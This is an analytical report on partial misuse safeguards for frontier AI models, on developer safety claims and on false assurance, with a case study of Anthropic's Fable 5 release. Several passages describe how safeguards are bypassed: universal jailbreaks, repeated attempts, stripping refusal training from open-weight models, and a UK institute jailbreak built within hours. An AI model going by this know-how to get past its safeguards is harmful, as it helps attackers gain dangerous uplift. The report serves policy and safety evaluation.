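# False Assurance from Partial AI Misuse Safeguards: Developer Safety Claims, Audits and Regulation

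## Misuse safeguards, jailbreaks and the worry about false assurance

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, use misuse safeguards, which are measures that make it harder for a user to get harmful help from a model. The gravest harm is catastrophic misuse, the use of a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Almost all of today's safeguards are partial, meaning that someone with enough skill, time or money can break them. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Since then, developers have based much of their argument for releasing such models on these safeguards.

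A safeguard claim is a developer's public statement about how well its safeguards work or whether they suffice. Critics of these claims worry about false assurance, meaning confidence in a safeguard that exceeds what the evidence supports and that changes what people decide. An official who overrates a filter but would have approved the same release anyway has a mistaken belief, but this does not count as false assurance. The political form of the worry is older than the current safeguards. AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme on algorithms and society, complained of "safety washing" in an opinion piece on the first AI safety summit.

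### What stands between a request and an answer

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The oldest layer of protection is inside the model itself. A raw model tries to answer whatever someone asks, so developers put it through refusal training. They show it examples of requests to decline, reward it for declining, attack it themselves, and then train it on the attacks that worked. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A prompt that the training did not anticipate can therefore still draw out that ability. Developers also need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which people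 keep finding new failures and developers keep responding to them. Removing dangerous material before training would limit the ability itself, but knowledge of pathogens is also useful for vaccine research.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's requests or answers and block those they score as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses two stages of classifiers, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A probe screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and a second classifier makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

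Tuning a classifier to miss fewer harmful requests also makes it block more innocent ones. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The margin does not solve the deeper problem that text seldom reveals purpose. A hospital's security tester and an intruder can type the same question about the same software. They differ, as Anthropic puts it in its list of what the Fable 5 classifiers block, in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

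Some misuse shows up only as a pattern over days or weeks, so developers monitor accounts after the fact. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how the company handles a suspicious biology question. It blocks the answer, runs an automated review, brings in a human reviewer where needed, and may suspend the account. Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. By then, the hackers had already begun. Monitoring is also limited because the volume of traffic is enormous, companies are wary of barring legitimate customers, and a banned user can open another account.

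Finally, developers can control who gets access by checking identities, blocking countries under sanctions, or reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted users. Anthropic (2026), for example, released the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to a restricted group as Mythos 5, with fewer. Identity checks provide evidence of who a user is, which a classifier cannot. But people can use stolen identities or disguise their location, and a vetted user may still have bad intentions.

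These safeguards are weaker or absent in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model without the developer's filters, they have no account for the developer to monitor, and they can change the parameters that encode the refusal training. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes reversing that training as relatively straightforward with current models. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

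Developers of hosted models respond to the weakness of individual safeguards by saying that they use several layers together. This approach is usually compared to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. If three layers each miss one attempt in ten and the misses are independent, one attempt in a thousand passes all three, but if whatever fools one layer also fools the others, one in ten still gets through. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that "Bypassing one doesn’t bypass the others". Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if this is true, which is plausible for a classifier and a human reviewer but less obvious for two AI systems that learned from similar examples. Published tests do not settle the matter because, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating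 Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes, current evaluations largely concern model-level safeguards and do not cover all the other layers, which include access controls and later monitoring.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. The *Second Key Update* reports that in tests of prompt injection, a family of attacks closely related to those discussed here, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, this would mean the safeguards stopped about 93% of single attempts. Monitoring therefore matters even where the classifiers are good, because the risk depends heavily on how many tries someone gets before the developer notices.

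### Jailbreak, uplift and residual risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards exist to block. Suppose a school runs a homework chatbot trained to give hints and never final answers. A pupil who finds a wording that makes it print the answer has jailbroken it. A wording that works for only one exercise on fractions is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as a wording that works for most of the mathematics course. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies distinguishes universal jailbreaks from a model's saying something toxic once. A universal jailbreak is a recipe that someone can use repeatedly throughout a task that takes many exchanges.

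Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and sources give. A jailbroken model that only repeats readily available information provides no uplift, however embarrassing the transcript. The baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before anyone else would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but the same output today would give none because scanners now detect the flaw.

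Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. At the school, it consists of the cheating that still goes on and the harm this does to pupils' learning. Counting jailbreaks doesn't measure residual risk, because one trick that the whole class shares may leave more of it than twenty that nobody uses.

### Where developers make their claims

Most people encounter safeguard claims in launch posts, the announcements that accompany new models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Developers also publish system cards, which are longer documents reporting a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as a tailored set meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cyber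 safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. A developer can consistently believe that its safeguards are breakable and that they are robust enough for release, so the disagreement is over how much protection is enough.

These documents are based on a safety framework, a developer's published rules linking capability thresholds to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make a weapon, certain safeguards must be in place before release. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Many of the frameworks call for reassessing the risk once safeguards are in place, through a residual-risk analysis or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably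 safe in a stated setting. The evidence often comes from red-teaming, authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to measure or improve them. Some developers also issue separate risk reports; Anthropic links to a redacted one, dated August 2026, from the system card of a later model.

AI companies differ in how much they disclose about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined their biological safeguards reasonably well, that Google DeepMind had shared almost no information about its own, and that xAI had announced "filters" without explaining what the term meant.

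### The worry as a chain of four claims

Written out as an argument, the worry about false assurance goes like this:

1. Skilled people can break the safeguard.
2. The developer describes the safeguard as adequate, or its audience understands it to be adequate.
3. Decision-makers relax as a result. A company releases sooner, say, or a regulator asks for less.
4. More harm follows than if they had not relaxed.

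Each claim on this list can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one does little to support the next. People often infer the last claim directly from the first, and news of a jailbreak can encourage this.

Red-teaming tests whether people can break a safeguard, and hardly anyone disputes that they can. Davies (2025) reported that his team had succeeded against every frontier system it tested, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The open question is how much it costs to break a safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that this cost differs more than a hundredfold between leading models. A breakable safeguard need not worry a developer if breaking it costs more than the misuse would be worth to an attacker.

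The claim about adequacy needs evidence of what developers wrote and separate evidence of how officials, journalists and customers understood it, because readers may ignore a careful hedge. The safeguard may also be adequate against the attackers it is supposed to stop, in which case confidence in it is not false and the rest of the chain does not follow.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Showing that decision-makers did this requires comparing their decisions with what they would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an unusually clear example of a safeguard changing a decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, where it explains that a very broad classifier allowed it to release the model while it refined the safeguard, instead of delaying the release by weeks or months. This shows that the safeguard influenced the decision, but not that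 anyone was overconfident in it. Some decision-makers also become more cautious. The US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with export controls that took the model offline three days after its launch.

The claim about harm is the hardest to test because it concerns something that did not happen. Critics may mean only that the same safeguards would have led to less harm if people had been more vigilant, or they may make the stronger claim that the safeguards left everyone worse off than having none. If a safeguard stops a share *s* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it becomes a net loss only when relaxed vigilance multiplies the attempts, or the damage each one does, by more than 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is ten for a safeguard that stops 90% of these attempts and two for one that stops half. The stronger claim is therefore most credible for a weak safeguard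 that people trust a great deal, and rather hard to believe for a strong one. Both claims fail wherever the attacker could have got equivalent help elsewhere, since then there was no uplift to prevent.

### The case for imperfect protection

Defenders of partial safeguards can accept the first claim in the chain. Many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience to get past a good classifier, and stopping them is worth something even if others get through. Getting through has also become harder. Davies reported that the expert work needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within about six months, and that jailbreaks for biological misuse took far longer than those for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to engineering effort, since he found only a weak correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. By contrast,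 the *Second Key Update* suggests that breaking safeguards may be taking less effort relative to building them. But its leading example is the planting of malicious documents in training data, which is a different attack from jailbreaking a finished product, so Davies's timings bear more directly on the question.

Safeguards that slow attackers down also give developers more time to respond. If a jailbreak takes seven hours, monitors have seven hours to notice the attempt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that current safeguards are not robust, but they observe that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Most security works this way. Vendors patch bugs in an operating system rather than withdraw it. Anthropic makes the same comparison but concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch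 than jailbreaks.

Not everyone who doubts safeguards concludes that developers should withhold their models. In an essay announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. On that view, the model is the wrong place to look for safety. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. Rescorla, who rates guardrails on hosted models as "modestly effective", wants policymakers to focus on the downstream effects of misuse because sophisticated users can switch to open models.

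The comparison with ordinary security holds up to a point. Banks tolerate imperfect fraud controls because they can survive the fraud and see enough of it to know how well the controls work. For a developer guarding against a biological attack, even one success might be too many, and the absence of attacks so far could reflect either good safeguards or a shortage of people trying. Bengio and colleagues name limited evidence on how safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. NTI's *Risky Business* calls OpenAI's layers a commendable step but treats their performance in practice as the real test. Whether stopping 99% of attempts is a good result depends on whether the remaining 1% come from people with no serious intent to cause harm or from the only people with a laboratory.

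## How a breakable safeguard becomes the reason to release a dangerous model

Developers have to answer that question before each launch, generally without knowing who the remaining 1% will be. They follow roughly the same steps. A developer tests what its model can do and compares the results with a capability threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the developer adds safeguards, judges whether they are enough, and releases the model. Anthropic has described these steps in some detail for Claude Fable 5, including who decides and on what evidence.

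### From capability test to release

Anthropic runs most of its capability tests in-house and hires outside specialists for others. Its *System Card* (2026) covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In the exercise that gave Anthropic most cause for concern about new biological weapons, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert beat all three pairs that had one, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Other results were more reassuring. When five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, every plan had critical gaps. The samples are tiny, as in much of the evidence at this step, because tests with skilled people are slow and expensive.

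Anthropic then compares the results with its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold, though it admitted that this was hard to say with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one but called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models, and it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances. Company specialists write the analysis, and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination, which depends heavily on how they interpret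 the trials. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers the next model in the series, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model's failure to give red-teamers strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

Anthropic had also redefined the higher threshold on May 26, 2026, two weeks before the launch. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other routes to a new weapon. He also thinks a developer should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when a release is pending. The revision may have mattered less than it seems, because Anthropic acted much as if the model had crossed the threshold,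 adding classifiers that keep it from answering most biology and chemistry requests.

Anthropic writes in the system card that where its safeguards already keep risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less then depends on the answer. This is sensible if the safeguards hold, but if they fail, the developer has released a model whose dangerous abilities it examined less closely because it trusted the safeguards.

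Developers have the most discretion when they judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed seven criteria for the company's safeguards, including several layers of defence, quick repair of jailbreaks and continuing monitoring. For red-teaming, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote left open how many hours the testers should spend, how much access they should have and what would count as a pass. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard without estimating how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

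Under Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. The people who judge whether the protection is good enough therefore also run the company that profits from the release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, which must both approve the decision only if the case for deployment relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report.

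Anthropic gave a qualitative assessment of Fable 5. It called the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons low but "not negligible". It called the risk from new weapons low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty.

### The change of 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) distinguishes two ways to show that an AI system is safe. A developer can show that the system lacks dangerous abilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until May 2025, developers relied on the first argument for biological weapons, though Stein-Perlman had already complained that their test results did not support it. Then, within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all switched to the second. Each said that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists, though not states,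 to make biological weapons, and that its safeguards contained the danger.

The new argument has two parts, because an extremist could either misuse the hosted model or get hold of a stolen copy and run it without safeguards. Stein-Perlman's account of what each company offered comes to this:

| Developer | Model (2025) | Against misuse of the hosted model | Against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
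| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May) | Classifiers, with a published plan and decent evidence | Protection from criminal groups, but not from insiders who can get access to the model |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent (July), GPT-5 (August) | Classifiers, with a published plan and decent evidence | Risk "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers specified |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Classifiers, with almost no information about them | The security level its own framework recommends, which Stein-Perlman considers too low |
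| xAI | Grok 4 (July) | "Filters", with no explanation | Protection from motivated non-state thieves, which he finds very implausible |

xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. It also stated that, even without filters, its models answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% when someone used a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman found that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, though he allowed that xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. Anthropic, for one, did that openly. Its first classifiers covered only biological weapons, and it said they were not meant to stop people from obtaining single, commonly available facts.

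Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 without having decided whether it crossed the threshold. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". The company switched on the stronger safeguards as a precaution and kept testing after the launch. This was cautious in that Anthropic did not wait for proof of danger before protecting against it, but it also let the company sell the model before finishing the test. Without the safeguards, the unresolved test would presumably have delayed the launch, if the company had kept to its policy.

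Perrigo also reports that Anthropic believes its policy gives it a financial reason to build safeguards on time, because it would lose customers if the policy stopped it from releasing new models. That is probably true, but the same incentive also favours judging the safeguards good enough once they are built.

On balance, the change made developers' arguments more candid and easier to test, because outsiders can attack a safeguard, while it is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability. But the decision to release the model now depends much more on the safeguard, so a serious jailbreak undermines that decision.

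### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

On paper, Anthropic could release a dangerous model in 2025 only if it judged its safeguards sufficient. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing development.

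Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are still demanding. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, and it plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the 2025 ones. But it will not commit to all the recommendations if others ignore them because, it argues, if careful developers pause alone, careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay in a few cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can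 automate AI research, and says it may pause in others.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also acknowledges that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and he holds the company responsible.

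The change mainly affects the fourth step of the release procedure. Under the old policy, the company was not supposed to release a model unless it judged its protection adequate. Now it must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. A company with fairly weak safeguards can conclude that they do if it expects large enough benefits.

The other companies offer less to compare. OpenAI still argued that its safeguards were sufficient in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. As of August 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also let competitors' conduct affect the protections they require.

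### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's clearest use of safeguards to justify a release came in cybersecurity, where its framework sets no threshold. Version 3.4 of the framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, this was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. He thought that open access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes Anthropic's statement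 that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's executives withheld the model at their own discretion, which would also allow them to release a model in future.

Anthropic released a Mythos-level model for general use on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. The danger had not gone down since then. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's cyber tests. But the safeguards had changed. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

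Anthropic gave several pieces of evidence that this work had succeeded. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. Outside bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

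The standard the evidence had to meet is less clear. In April, Anthropic had hoped to release such a model once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse". In June it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before people used them on a large scale. Those two aims are compatible if detection works well. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* offered another standard, that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Safeguards could meet this standard without reliably preventing misuse, since those models may not be safe either.

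The statement was a response to the export controls that took Fable 5 offline until July 1. In the settlement that followed, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. This gives outsiders a larger part in gathering the evidence but no power to decide on releases, although Anthropic says it favours a legal process through which the government could block unsafe ones.

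### When having a safeguard lowers expected harm

A simple model helps to show what is at stake in cases like this. Let *H* be the harm to expect if a developer releases a model without safeguards, and let *e* be the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards exist, the developer releases the model with them, and the expected harm is (1 − *e*)*H*. If they do not exist, the developer may hold the model back, or it may release it anyway. Call the chance that it releases it anyway *q*. The expected harm is then *qH*. Having the safeguards available lowers expected harm only if

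(1 − *e*)*H* < *qH*, which means *q* > 1 − *e*.

If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the break-even value of *q* is 0.1. If *H* is 100 units, the expected harm from a release with safeguards is 10. If there was an even chance that the developer would have released the model without safeguards, the expected harm without them is 50, so the safeguards reduce it by 40. If the chance was only one in twenty, the expected harm without them is 5, so the safeguards double it by making the release possible. This is the same break-even calculation as the earlier one for relaxed vigilance, with safeguards here making release 1/*q* times as likely.

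The result depends on *q*, which nobody can observe. Taken literally, Anthropic's 2025 commitment sets *q* to zero for a catastrophically dangerous model, and when *q* is zero, any imperfect safeguard raises expected harm. So the more one trusts a developer's promise to withhold such a model, the worse its safeguards look in this calculation. If the developer drops the promise, the safeguards look better only because release without them has become more likely.

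Mythos Preview is good evidence that *q* was low in the spring of 2026, because Anthropic had a dangerous model and kept it from the public. It is less clear how long Anthropic would have continued to withhold it. Suppose it would have waited three months and then released the model without safeguards. If harm accumulates evenly, the public would have been exposed for nine months of that year, making the effective value of *q* 0.75. Releasing the model immediately with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm would then have been much safer.

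*e* is uncertain too. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to prevent 99% or 50% of the harm. On average, 25.5% of the harm gets through, so *q* has to exceed about a quarter. A developer that looked only at the better case would put the break-even at 1%.

Safeguards also have to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed them, until April 2026. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman warned that some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. The extra risk from Anthropic's gap may have been small, since the company presumably knows more about its contractors than about anonymous customers, but laboratory tests of a classifier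 would not have revealed it.

The model's largest omission is the benefit of release. Let *B* be that benefit, and assume for simplicity that safeguards do not reduce it. Having them available is then an improvement if

(1 − *q*)*B* + (*q* − (1 − *e*))*H* > 0.

When the developer would certainly have withheld the model, this reduces to *B* > (1 − *e*)*H*, so in the example above the benefits must exceed 10 units. Anthropic's current policy requires roughly this judgement. Reasonable people can disagree about it, especially since the benefits go largely to customers and the company while the harm could fall on anyone.

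Defensive uses are part of *B*, but they should be credited to the release that makes them possible. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. Fable 5's classifiers block much of this work along with the attacks, so the defensive gains from the underlying model's strongest cyber abilities come mostly from the restricted version, Mythos 5. Those gains are a weak reason to release Fable 5 to the public. The case for releasing it has to rest on its value for ordinary programming, research and office work.

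The model also treats withholding as harmless, but keeping an AI system from the public does not remove all the risk. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the system.

### Withholding, competitors and staged access

In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic judged that its new biological safeguards significantly reduce risk "relative to a deployment of Claude Fable 5 without these safeguards". Critics would mostly accept this but object to the comparison, because an unprotected public release was hardly a realistic option for a company that had just withheld Mythos Preview. Compared with continued withholding, a release adds some risk even with very good safeguards, and the developer has to show that the benefits justify it. On this view, the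 comparison with an unprotected release encourages false assurance because it makes an increase in risk look like a reduction.

Anthropic would reply that competitors will release similar models anyway. That can affect the calculation in two ways. If equally dangerous models are already available elsewhere, one more release adds little harm, so *H* is small. The break-even value of *q* stays the same, but the benefits count for more against the remaining harm. And if a competitor's launch would have pushed Anthropic into releasing without safeguards, *q* rises. Both arguments relied on forecasts in June 2026, when Anthropic was also saying that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. They get stronger as competitors catch up, so they support a delayed release better than an immediate one.

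Staged access was also an option, between withholding a model and releasing it generally. A developer first gives a dangerous capability to a few vetted users and widens the group as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and continued with Mythos 5. It also planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists, who would get the model with the biological safeguards removed and the cyber ones in place. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Staged access keeps much of the defensive benefit while giving the capability to far fewer people. But everyone outside the group goes without it, including honest researchers at organisations that nobody has vetted yet, and in June Anthropic had no clear timeline for admitting more of them.

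The option of releasing a model only to vetted users makes a general release harder to justify. The extra benefits of expanding access from vetted users to everyone must exceed the extra risks, even if the total benefits of a public launch exceed its total risks. Those extra benefits may not include the most valuable defensive uses, because vetted access may already allow them.

Anthropic could fairly answer that Fable 5 was itself a form of staged access, since the public got most of the model and vetted users got the rest. But the release changed what kept the public from the dangerous part. In April, Anthropic would not give outsiders the account they needed to get Mythos-level help with an attack. From June, anyone could have an account with the same class of model, and the barrier was a set of classifiers that Anthropic expected people to break eventually.

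## How developers word their claims about safeguards

The first paragraph of Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 said the company had "made [the model] safe for general use". Further down, in the part about classifiers, the post said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks, which unlock most harmful requests in a domain, was "likely impossible". Both statements can be true, but checking them would take different evidence, and someone who reads only the first will form a different picture of the risk from someone who reads both.

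### Five kinds of claim

Safeguard claims fall into roughly five kinds, though a single sentence often mixes two or three of them.

| Kind | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Anthropic: Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Evidence that the model is unsafe, in whatever sense the developer meant |
| Comparative | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol | A test in which equally skilled attackers break the newer model as easily as the older one |
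| Procedural | Anthropic: a bug bounty on its classifiers ran to "over 1,000 hours of testing" | Records showing that testers spent less time, or attacked something else |
| Threshold | OpenAI: GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | A risk estimate above the limit, if the developer has named a limit |
| Quantitative | Anthropic: an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks | A repeat of the test with a clearly higher figure |

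A categorical claim that a model is "safe" can't be refuted until the reader works out what "safe" means. Anthropic presumably didn't mean that Fable 5 would never give harmful help, since it reported in its launch-day system card that about 3% of the model's answers assisted with the harm in a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic worded the claim more carefully, writing that red-teaming was essential to validating that the model was "safe enough to make generally available". The word "enough" gives readers more reason to ask how safe the model is. Most categorical claims about safeguards probably also depend on a threshold that the developer doesn't state.

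What a comparative claim means depends on what is being compared. OpenAI called the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models "our most robust yet", comparing them with its own earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that Sol, the flagship version, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, and the finished product may have done better than the version SecureBio tested, but anyone who took the claim to mean "among the most robust available" would have been wrong on this measure. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol, but how reassuring that was depended on how robust Sol had been. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Fable 5 resisted automated hacking attacks far better than Claude Opus 4.8, but gave slightly fewer harmless answers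 on the test of single harmful requests (96.9% against 97.5%).

A procedural claim describes what a developer did, so it remains true whatever the result. The same words can also cover different testing from one release to the next. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, the version after Fable 5, Anthropic cited "external testing" by METR, a research organisation, on automated AI research. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test the related Mythos 5.1 before release. Readers who remembered that the institute had helped test Fable 5 could easily have assumed that "external testing" still included it.

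Threshold claims need a limit, and developers often express it only in words. A critic cannot show that OpenAI failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without knowing how much would have been sufficient. Words such as "low" have the same problem. Anthropic called the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models low in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card and very low in the detailed section. With Fable 5.1 it changed the assessment from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents had made it less certain. The change is informative, but two readers could both accept the new rating while having in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

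Numerical claims are the easiest to refute and therefore the most useful, provided that the developer describes the test. The automated attacker behind the 5% figure had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. In another test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, on average after 27 turns. Readers who see that average can ask what the model did in those 27 turns, which would hardly occur to someone reading the launch post, where Anthropic wrote that the classifiers prevent "any progress" on its cyber tests. In the card, Anthropic also expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by leading experts. This is its boldest prediction there and one of the most testable, because a good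 outside team could check it in a week.

### One test result in four accounts

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and printed the findings in the system card in the institute's own words. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days of work, they extended it to agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps using software tools. The jailbreak "sometimes" got the model through several harmful steps, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. They were still modifying the attack and thought it might yet succeed. They warned that these were interim results from a short test in an unfamiliar setting, and that the time and effort they spent did not show how Fable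 5's safeguards compared with others.

Anthropic reduced this to a clause in the main text of the launch post, which said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", although the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test. The sentence is accurate and has a footnote, but "progress towards" suggests unfinished work, when the testers had already completed a jailbreak for single questions. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests in the outside partner's test. Readers of the main text could therefore conclude that the safeguards were strongest against single questions, even though the institute had bypassed them with such questions within hours. The two results are compatible because the partner used known techniques and the institute developed its own.

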